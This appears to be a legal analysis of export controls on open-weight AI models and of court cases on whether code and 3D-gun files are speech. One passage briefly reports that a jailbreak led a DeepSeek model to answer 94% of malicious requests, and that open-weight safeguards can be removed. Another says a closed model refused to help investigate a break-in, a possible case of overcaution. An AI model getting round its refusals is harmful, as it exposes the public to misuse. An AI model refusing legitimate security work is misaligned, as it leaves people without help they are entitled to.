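Oddly, the publication exclusion means that a developer may need a licence to share its weights with one foreign company that promises to guard them, but not to publish them to everyone in the world, including armies and criminal groups.

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 is an extreme example. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026), the Commerce Department required a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. On the wording of section 734.7, it could instead have posted both models' weights online, and they would then no longer have been subject to the EAR. The government might have answered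 that the upload itself was an unlicensed export, or looked for another power to stop it, but it would have been contradicting BIS's earlier account of how publication works.

One reply to this objection is that companies will not give away what they sell. That is a fair prediction about Anthropic, which sells access to its models. It is less convincing for a company that sells chips or cloud services and profits when free models spread, and it does not cover an employee who posts the weights out of conviction.

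Another reply is that controlling a public file is futile. That justifies leaving a file alone once it is public, but it does not justify letting the developer publish it without permission. A regulator could require permission for the first release and ignore every later copy, much as the State Department's reading of the ITAR would.

The better defence of the exclusion is that requiring a permit to publish raises constitutional problems that requiring a permit to ship does not. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, class restrictions on open model release as an administrative prior restraint, although they think the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights themselves. The digital rights organisation EFF has opposed limits on publishing unclassified software since the encryption disputes of the 1990s, and it argues that export controls on language models would deprive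 activists and ordinary users of tools they need to express themselves. BIS avoided this dispute in 2025 by not controlling open weights. If it decides that an open release has become too dangerous, it will have to amend section 734.7 and defend the amendment in court.

Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious candidate. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 70 of them just to hold one copy, or about 18 if each weight is compressed to half a byte. Few people can run such a model at home. The chip rule of November 2026 somewhat strengthens this approach. Morrison Foerster reports that it restricts remote access and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,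 Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

Limiting chips mostly restricts how many copies of a model someone can run. The new control on renting chips to Chinese companies begins at roughly 760 H100s, which could hold about ten uncompressed copies of K3. Such a limit might hamper a government that wants to run thousands of hacking agents at once, but it would do little to stop a group that needs one copy to answer questions about a pathogen.

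BIS can also restrict services. Under its rules on "US persons", Americans need a licence to knowingly support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence work, even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer could therefore break the law by adapting a public model for a foreign missile programme, even though the programme's staff could download the model freely.

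### Doubtful cases of publication

Some releases are not clearly public or private. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. That was probably not publication, because Meta could turn applicants away. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one with "no access controls". This may be too strict, since clause (1) accepts subscriptions, which require people to sign up. A page probably qualifies if it automatically gives the file to anyone who enters a name and an email address, but probably does not if someone reviews each request or refuses certain nationalities.

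A research-only licence is harder to assess. Section 734.7 covers restrictions on dissemination, so a licence that forbids commercial use but lets anyone copy and share the weights should pass. A licence that forbids sharing may pass too, although the wording suggests otherwise. The condition is probably aimed at confidentiality agreements and similar limits on who may learn the contents. If it covered every ban on copying, newspapers would not count as published, because copyright stops subscribers from reprinting them. On this reading, a developer who gives the weights to anyone who asks has published them, even if everyone must get their copy from the developer's website. A cautious exporter would ask BIS before relying on this.

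About a week after Meta began sharing LLaMA, someone posted the weights online as a torrent, which users download from one another. Section 734.7 does not specify who must make a file public, or whether they need the owner's consent. Read literally, it would release a leaked model from export control for everyone, including the company that lost it. BIS could reasonably answer that the owner's legal right to have copies taken down is itself a restriction on dissemination, but that position becomes harder to defend once the file is on thousands of computers. The leaker can still face prosecution for stealing trade secrets. Under the 2025 rule, a leak might also have loosened the control on other companies' models, because Note 2 depended on the best "published" model and did not exclude stolen ones.

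A developer may also withdraw weights after publishing them. In April 2024 a Microsoft team posted a model called WizardLM-2 under a permissive licence and took it down within about a day, explaining that it had missed a required safety test. Users had already made copies that they were free to repost, and they did, so the weights stayed published in practice. If a developer withdraws a file before anyone downloads it, the file arguably still counts as published under the wording of section 734.7, because the public could have downloaded it. A regulator would reasonably object that nobody outside the company has a copy and that the purpose of the exclusion no longer applies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) directs exporters who are unsure to a procedure for asking BIS.

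### Informational materials and the right to receive them

Export rules govern what leaves the United States. To restrict foreign models coming in, the President would most likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. It lets the President prohibit transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat.

Congress passed the Berman Amendment in 1988, after officials had used trade embargoes to stop foreign books and magazines, and widened it in 1994. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate "directly or indirectly" the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format and whether or not anyone pays. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds.

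The amendment has an exception for exports controlled under certain provisions of an older export statute. The exception applies only to exports, so a President could not use it to keep out a Chinese weight file. The amendment has limited effect on controls over weights leaving the country, because it limits only emergency powers and BIS now issues export controls mainly under a separate 2018 statute.

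It is debatable whether a weight file counts as "informational material" under IEEPA. The statute's list is not exhaustive, covers every format, and includes CD-ROMs, which can hold programs. But nearly everything on the list is something people read, watch or listen to. In 2024 the Commerce Department used supply-chain rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, so it evidently does not think all software qualifies.

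In 2020, two federal courts applied the amendment to the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. They blocked restrictions on the app, reasoning that these would indirectly regulate the videos and other material that users exchanged. A weight file contains no videos or articles, so the government would probably have a stronger case than it had against TikTok. A challenger would have to persuade a court either that the numbers are information in themselves or that a ban on the file indirectly restricts what people produce with it.

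Congress can also legislate without using IEEPA, in which case the amendment does not apply and only the Constitution limits what it can do. The main precedent on foreign publications is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold foreign mail that officials considered communist political propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office detained a copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent, holding that the government could not require people to make an official request for their mail, which might expose them to suspicion.

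The decision protected the American reader, so it did not matter whether a publisher in Beijing had any First Amendment rights. The principle could help an American company that wants to download Kimi K3. A rule that made users register with the government before downloading Chinese weights would closely resemble the Post Office's card. But the company would first have to show that weights are speech, as Lamont's magazine plainly was.

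*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is a more recent precedent against challengers. The Supreme Court considered a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, but upheld it because the government had a good reason to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. That reason is much weaker for open weights, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers need not send any data to China. The government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden flaws or weak safeguards.

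### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models were widespread before Kimi K3. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reports that by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Moonshot's release alarmed officials because K3 cost much less than comparable American models. They also accused Moonshot of "distillation", or training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

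The security concerns are better supported. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes government tests in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests after testers applied a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. These results show that the tested model had weak safeguards. Open weights from any country have the same problem, because users can remove the safeguards.

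Officials suggested several responses, including an emergency declaration under IEEPA and what Just Security calls the "puzzling" idea of export controls on imports. Some had been considered before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American exports. Commerce also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, but the release of K3 revived interest in them.

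The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, such as chips or unpublished software. An American who downloads a public file sends the company nothing that the EAR control, so Axios's source was wrong to say that a designation would effectively cut off US access without a licence. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025. According to Just Security, Hugging Face used z.AI's open model GLM 5.2 in 2026 to investigate a break-in to its systems, after a closed American model refused to help. A listing would not remove a laboratory's current model from anyone's computer, though it might deter American customers and would make it harder for the laboratory to train its next one.

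The emergency declaration and the supply-chain rules would both run into the Berman Amendment, because both depend on IEEPA. They would be easier to defend if they targeted paid services and left downloads alone, although a court could still find that they restrict information indirectly. The hosting order would have raised a similar problem and a question under *Lamont* about how much the government can burden Americans who want to receive a foreign publication. In a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also pointed to "first amendment speech issues" and said that a ban was ultimately impossible because the weights are freely available online. A ban could not recall the copies, but it could keep the models out of large companies and cloud services, whose lawyers would insist on compliance.

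According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for restrictions, and that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a general ban.

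So far the government has mostly restricted its own use of DeepSeek. In July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and stop buying them, and it published the order three months later (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It is based on a 2018 procurement law, so the Berman Amendment does not affect it, and the government has wide freedom to choose its own software.

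Similarly, companies that want the Commerce Department's support to sell American AI abroad must exclude Chinese companies' open-weight models from their proposals, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for AI developers relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models.

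*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over the distillation allegations. The DeepSeek order does not apply to private businesses or individuals, who can still download and run the models.

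## Source code as speech

A developer who challenges an export control on a file under the First Amendment must first persuade a court that the file is speech. US courts began considering this question in the 1990s, when the government still licensed encryption software as a munition. Programmers who wanted to publish such software brought three of the four leading cases. Film studios brought the fourth, against a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

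### The book and the disk

In February 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied that its rules did not cover the book. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defence article, so he needed a licence to export it. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

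Judge Richey ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Karn had argued that people could read the code on a screen, and that its comments could only be for people, because computers ignore them. Richey assumed, without deciding, that code with comments was speech. He declined to rule on code without comments, which he called "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

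Richey could leave that question open because he thought the level of scrutiny depended on the government's reason for the rule. Officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages, and did not object to what a reader might learn from the disk. He therefore treated the rule as content-neutral and applied the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. Karn objected that the code was already available abroad, in the book and on the internet. Richey would not consider this objection because he saw it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy.

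That made the test very easy to pass. It is hard to judge whether a rule furthers an important interest without asking whether foreigners already have the code. Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use, and Richey thought this was enough to make it rational to treat the book differently. The distinction was weak even then, since anyone could type the code in. Today a phone camera and an AI model can turn a printed listing into a working program in minutes.

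*Karn* carries little weight as precedent. One trial judge decided it, and the appeals court did not rule on the constitutional question. It sent the case back in 1997 because the export rules had changed.

### A language for scientific ideas

Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output from which nobody can work out the input. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd, because a programmer could easily turn a hash function into encryption, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove that. He described the method in a paper and in source code, and later wrote English instructions that were an almost word-for-word translation of the code. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three, and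 exempted the paper only after he had sued.

In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the source code was speech. That December, she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (Patel, 1996). The Commerce Department then took over regulating encryption exports, and in 1997 Patel held its rules unconstitutional too, because they treated encryption software differently from other software.

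The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and lost two to one in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. Source code lets them describe a method exactly, and their colleagues can compile it and try to break it. Snuffle's code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

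The government argued that code is unlike a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. More importantly, she answered that even if code has a function, it does not lose its protection. She added in a footnote that if function settled the matter, the Supreme Court could have decided *O'Brien* by asking whether the burning draft card had kept O'Brien warm. She also pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license talking.

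The court found that the code was expressive and struck down the rules because of how the licensing worked, without applying intermediate scrutiny. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant to this kind of challenge. On this reasoning, a licensing rule aimed only at what code does can still be unconstitutional if it gives officials too much discretion.

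Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, and that exporting it was conduct. He wrote that most people who want encryption software want to use it and have no interest in discussing the code. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Fletcher answered that the government had offered no evidence on how often people use source code expressively. The government had submitted a statement that the National Security Agency wanted encryption software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of any ideas it contained.

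Nelson was probably right about most users, but the rules made no exception for researchers who wanted to discuss code, and some of them had begun to censor themselves. Fletcher limited her ruling to encryption source code as cryptographers use it, and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive.

### What authority *Bernstein* has

The Ninth Circuit's decision lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion and ordered a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). A withdrawn opinion is not binding, even on lower courts in the same circuit. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the larger group never ruled.

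After the government relaxed its encryption rules, the case returned to Patel, and Bernstein, now representing himself, challenged the new rules as well. In October 2003 she dismissed the suit because he no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post his paper and code. That is probably wrong, because Bernstein kept litigating after the rules changed, and the State Department had stopped being responsible for civilian encryption three years before the change. On either account, no appeals court replaced the withdrawn opinion.

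Lawyers can still cite Patel's rulings and Fletcher's reasoning as persuasive authority, and other courts have done so. EFF, which represented Bernstein for much of the case, credits the litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech". EFF relied on that principle in 2026 when it opposed the export order on Anthropic's models. But a court would have to find binding authority for the principle elsewhere.

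### Ideas about programming

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled on whether the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but he needed one for an electronic copy if the code was of a controlled kind. A district court ruled against him because it found that the function of source code overshadows its expressive nature.

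A unanimous court reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000). Chief Judge Martin, who wrote the opinion, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means" by which programmers exchange information and ideas about their work. In his view, the code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it.

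Martin described that later stage but did not reach it. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule would reduce them directly and materially. He accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but said the record did not settle whether it did so here. Because the rules had just changed, he sent the case back to the district court to consider the new ones.

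*Junger* and *Karn* apply the same test differently. Under Judge Richey's approach in *Karn*, the government had only to state its policy. Judge Martin's approach in *Junger* would have required evidence, and Karn's point about code already available abroad would have been hard to ignore.

### A program that unlocks films

The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) is the only one of the four appeals in which the court applied intermediate scrutiny and reached a final result. Film studios scramble the films on DVDs, and licensed players hold the keys to unscramble them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player, and wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player, but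 anyone with the program could also copy films.

Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. That November he posted an article about DeCSS on the magazine's website and included the program, in both source code and object code. He testified that leaving it out would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people to offer technology to the public if it is designed mainly to get around copy protection. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley not to post the program or knowingly link to sites that carried it.

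In *Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that DeCSS was speech. It reasoned that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven, and that programmers learn from reading each other's code. The court then distinguished its earlier decision in *Vartuli*, which concerned software that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to obey the software with "no second-guessing", and the court had allowed the government to require the sellers to register as trading advisers. The court explained in *Corley* that a programmer can communicate through code with the computer, the user or another programmer. The First Amendment never protects communication with the computer and does not always protect communication with the user, but *Vartuli* had not involved communication between programmers.

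Corley still lost because the court treated code as a mixture of speech and function, and found that the copyright law was aimed only at the function. It reasoned that a person can run a program with one click and without understanding it, whereas a recipe has no effect until somebody understands it and decides to cook. It compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

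The ban then passed intermediate scrutiny. The government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films. Corley had not suggested any narrower restriction that would stop instant worldwide distribution, and the law did not have to be the least restrictive one possible. The appeals court also upheld the order against linking, which Kaplan had limited to people who knew that the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and linked in order to spread it. The court did not decide whether the limits had to be that strict.

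The comparison with keys is inexact. A key still opens the cell after the slogan on it is filed off, but DeCSS would not work with its information removed. The court acknowledged that the order also stopped Corley from conveying the speech in the code. He could still describe how the program worked, but the court itself said that programmers almost inevitably communicate in code.

Causation is also a problem. A program does nothing until someone runs it, so "function" partly stands for harm that other people may do later. Kaplan accepted this but thought the gap between publication and harm was very small for this kind of program, because some people will always use a tool that defeats a lock, and every recipient can send out perfect copies of both the tool and the films. This is a good argument about DeCSS, but it does not automatically cover a program that few people would misuse or one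 that is difficult to run.

### The test in practice

Together, the decisions suggest that code can be speech if it conveys information to people who can read it, and that a law aimed at what the code makes a computer do gets intermediate scrutiny. The point about scrutiny rests mainly on *Corley*, which binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. None of the four cases reached the Supreme Court.

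Suppose a security researcher finds a way to make hospital drug pumps deliver the wrong dose, and posts an article that includes working code. If a statute banned publishing programs that take control of medical devices, a court following *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would probably win if it could show that attackers use such code, and if the statute let the researcher describe the flaw in general terms. A statute against publishing "any material that explains weaknesses in medical devices" would face strict scrutiny because it would target what readers learn.

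If the researcher instead had to get an official's permission before publishing the code, *Bernstein* would be the closer comparison. The two decisions reached opposite results but are compatible. Corley was under a court order, issued after a trial, that enforced a rule written by Congress. Bernstein needed a licence from officials who could refuse it on vague grounds or delay indefinitely.

English descriptions are harder to classify. Fletcher thought Bernstein's instructions were even closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code, because they were in ordinary language. The *Corley* court would probably have agreed in 2001, when a programmer had to understand such a text before turning it into software. An AI model can now often turn it into software for someone who understands none of it. If a court relies on how much a person must understand to get a result, sufficiently detailed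 prose also starts to look functional. Fletcher's remark about spoken commands gives courts good reason to be wary of taking this logic that far.

### Kerr's padlock

Soon after *Junger*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that the decision's reasoning would make everything speech. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes at length, Kerr imagines someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The best way is to let the other person take one apart. By the same logic, the most instructive way to teach bank robbery is to rob a bank. Any object or act is an excellent source of information about itself, so if that were enough to make source code speech, nothing would separate speech from conduct.

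This is a strong objection to the sentence stating Martin's holding. Source code may be the most precise way to communicate ideas about itself, but the same is true of the padlock.

The best reply comes from Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers. According to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Tien argued that the First Amendment should presumptively cover any communication in which the speaker intends to be understood through "the conventional meaning of what the speaker says". Programming languages have such meanings. A programmer who reads "while" in a C program knows that it starts a loop, because C programmers have agreed on that meaning. The parts of a padlock have no agreed meanings, so someone who takes a padlock apart learns how it works by observation, as a geologist learns from a rock. People would also learn from the bank robbery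 by observation, unless the robber was staging it as a lesson for someone.

Tien's theory justifies the result in *Junger* but protects less than Martin's wording does, because it makes protection depend on the speaker's intention. A cryptographer who prints code in a journal intends readers to understand it. A company that sends the same code to a customer who will only compile and run it may not intend anyone to read it, so the code would be speech only in the first transfer. This fits both Fletcher's emphasis on how cryptographers use code and *Vartuli*, where the sellers' marketing mattered. The theory is harder to apply to public websites, where some visitors read the code and others just run it.

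Another possible reply to Kerr, that little harm follows if courts call too many things speech, holds for outright bans but not for licensing. A law against bank robbery would easily survive intermediate scrutiny. But if a padlock were speech, an export licence for padlocks would need the deadlines and judicial review that the *Bernstein* panel demanded, and so would a licence for almost anything else. Courts therefore need some way to exclude ordinary objects at the start, and shared conventional meaning is a better test than how much a thing can teach.

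### Object code

Compiling a program removes much of what helps people read it. A line of source code might divide a variable called "total" by one called "patients", with a comment explaining that the result is the average dose. The object code contains a few numbers that encode instructions to fetch two values and divide them, without the comment and usually without the names. An expert can work out that the program divides one value by another, but may never learn that the result is an average dose.

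Judge Patel reasoned in 1996 that object code was a protected language because it "still contains the text of the source program". This is mostly wrong about what compilers do. Judge Fletcher left the issue open, because Snuffle involved no object code and neither side had submitted evidence that cryptographers use object code expressively. Her ruling would still have let Bernstein publish object code, since she upheld Patel's broad order, reasoning that judges could not rewrite the regulations line by line. Judge Martin's holding in *Junger* covers only source code.

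In *Corley*, the Second Circuit considered both source code and object code, and it had undisputed evidence that experienced programmers can read object code and often do. The court said that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, and that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant. It did not declare all object code to be speech, but it asked only whether code conveys information that a human can understand, and some object code clearly does. Rozenshtein's claim that courts have wisely avoided repeating Patel's holding on object code therefore needs qualification.

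The courts' treatment of object code thus differed partly because they had different evidence. Whether object code is speech made no difference to Corley, who lost even though his program counted as speech. It would matter a great deal under a licensing rule like the one in *Bernstein*, because the government needs only a rational basis to license something that is not speech. Someone who wanted to publish a compiled program without a licence would need to show that people actually read such programs. The most convincing witnesses might be computer virus analysts, who read object code for a living because virus writers seldom publish the source.

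## Files for 3D-printed guns

Files for 3D-printed guns resemble model weights more closely than encryption programs do, because few people read them and a machine turns them into something that works. The company Defense Distributed has been fighting federal and state officials over such files since 2013, but no appeals court has decided whether any particular gun file is speech.

### The Liberator

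A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of plastic or metal under a computer's control. In early May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, posted files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days.

On 8 May the State Department's enforcement office wrote to Wilson that, by posting ten sets of files on its website, the group might have released technical data without the authorisation that the ITAR required. The office told him to take the files down while the department decided whether the ITAR covered them. Wilson did so and applied for a decision in June. The department took almost two years to give one.

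In May 2015 the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the department in Texas and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let the company post its files while the case went on. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that this harm outweighed the harm to the other side, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Robert Pitman denied the request. He treated the files as speech for the purposes of the motion, but thought the ITAR were content-neutral and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

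The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld Pitman's refusal by two votes to one in September 2016. The majority reasoned that wrongly granting the injunction would put the files online for good, while wrongly refusing it would silence the company only until the case ended. It did not say whether Pitman was right about the First Amendment. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the files were speech and that the department had imposed a prior restraint.

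The decision is weak authority for controlling gun files because it held only that Judge Pitman had not abused his discretion. The majority's argument about permanence would help the government in an early dispute over model weights, since weights cannot be recalled once posted, but neither can anything else posted online, including a newspaper article.

In January 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the government soon reversed its position. Everytown (2020), a group that campaigns for gun control, recalls that the State Department had worried about assassinations, aviation security and embargoed countries printing spare parts. In May 2018 the Trump administration nevertheless proposed moving export control of most non-military guns, and of the files for printing them, to the Commerce Department. The next month it settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let the company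 post its files while the proposal was pending and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs.

A group of states sued in Seattle, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the arrangement, a few days after the company had put its files back online. In November 2019 he struck the arrangement down because the department had not adequately explained why it no longer accepted its earlier warnings. The ruling concerned administrative procedure and left the free speech question open.

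When the government issued its final rules in January 2020, Washington, 21 other states and the District of Columbia sued again. They argued in part that loopholes would make the new limits on posting files easy to avoid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published*. Another judge kept the files under State Department control during the case. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted his order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department takes off its munitions list. Control of the files moved to the Commerce Department the following month.

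### Ready for insertion

The Commerce Department originally planned to apply its usual exclusion for published items, which would have freed a gun file from export control as soon as someone posted it. It received nearly 3,000 comments on its proposals, many from people worried about printable guns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) therefore added paragraph (c) to section 734.7.

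Under paragraph (c), a file stays subject to the EAR after someone posts it on the internet if it is for producing a complete firearm, or a frame or receiver, and is in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment. The frame or receiver is the part that houses the firing mechanism, and federal law treats it as the gun itself.

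The paragraph does not cover files for barrels or magazines. People can still publish books on gunmaking, discuss the designs, and hand or mail the files to other Americans inside the United States. BIS said it did not want to disturb what libraries and universities already hold, and that the danger came from how easily and untraceably files spread online. The State Department drew much the same line between Karn's book and his floppy disk.

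BIS defended the rule by arguing that the files are functional, because they can "cause a machine to use physical materials" to produce a gun, and that limiting their spread therefore does not violate the First Amendment. No appeals court has ruled on that argument.

The phrase "ready for insertion" is somewhat imprecise because a design goes through several formats before it is printed. An engineer draws the part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which stores its shapes and dimensions. The engineer can then export the surface as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer cuts the mesh into layers and writes G-code, lines of text that specify where the printer's nozzle moves and how much plastic it pushes out.

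BIS gives G-code and AMF as example formats and describes both as executable code. G-code is ready for a printer, but AMF is a mesh, which most printers cannot use until a slicer has converted it. "Ready" must therefore include files that need at least one automatic step. That makes it hard to explain why the term should exclude a CAD file that free software can export and slice with its default settings in a few minutes. A website could post the CAD file next to a link to the software.

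The most recent federal firearms rule did not change paragraph (c). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025), issued that September, undid most of the restrictions that the Biden administration had placed on gun exports in 2024. It amends nine parts of the EAR, but not Part 734, which defines "published". BIS said it was restoring the controls that existed at the end of the first Trump administration, when paragraph (c) was already part of the regulations.

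### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

New Jersey moved to restrict printable-gun files before the federal dispute ended. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing them for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The offence carries five to ten years in prison.

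The state law is broader than paragraph (c). It covers magazines and other components, applies to files sent by any means, and names CAD files. A file is covered if it "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make one of these items. Defense Distributed mailed USB drives to customers for a few months in 2018 and resumed online publication in 2020. It now screens visitors and turns away New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States.

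The company challenged the law, and the parties spent years disputing whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case. In 2023 a judge in New Jersey dismissed it. He found that the complaint contained too few facts to show that the files were expressive, told the company what to add, and invited it to try again. The company declined, presumably because it wanted a ruling that all code is speech.

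It lost that argument on 12 February 2026, when the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously upheld the dismissal. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) separates whether the First Amendment covers an activity from whether it protects that activity against a particular law, two questions that earlier courts had tended to treat as one. Code can be covered, but a court cannot assume that it is, because all code is functional. Anyone seeking protection must show that the regulated use of the code communicates ideas. If code has no expressive purpose, use or intent, the First Amendment does not apply.

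Krause lists what a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause departs from the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*. She rejects its comparison of source code to a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while running code often is not. She adopts Orin Kerr's objection to that decision and adds that a law against distributing computer viruses does not automatically violate the Constitution.

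The company also argued that its files were speech because they were information. It relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating and spreading information is speech. Krause treats that sentence as a side remark, since the Court was willing to assume that the data in the case were a mere commodity. She considers aeronautical charts a closer comparison. The Ninth Circuit likened a chart to a compass and contrasted it with a guide to wild mushrooms, which it considered pure thought and expression.

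The chart comparison is weaker than she suggests. The chart cases were about whether a publisher is liable when a faulty chart contributes to a plane crash. A court can treat a chart as a product for that purpose without letting the government ban people from publishing accurate charts.

Krause did not apply her test to the gun files because she thought the complaint was too vague to show which files the New Jersey law prohibited. Some were plain text files about federal gun statutes, which the law does not cover, and "files concerning" the Liberator might have been about the pistol's history. The complaint contained little about expression beyond the claim that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. She acknowledged that CAD files and files prepared for a printer may not fit the distinction between source code and object code, and left that question for another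 case.

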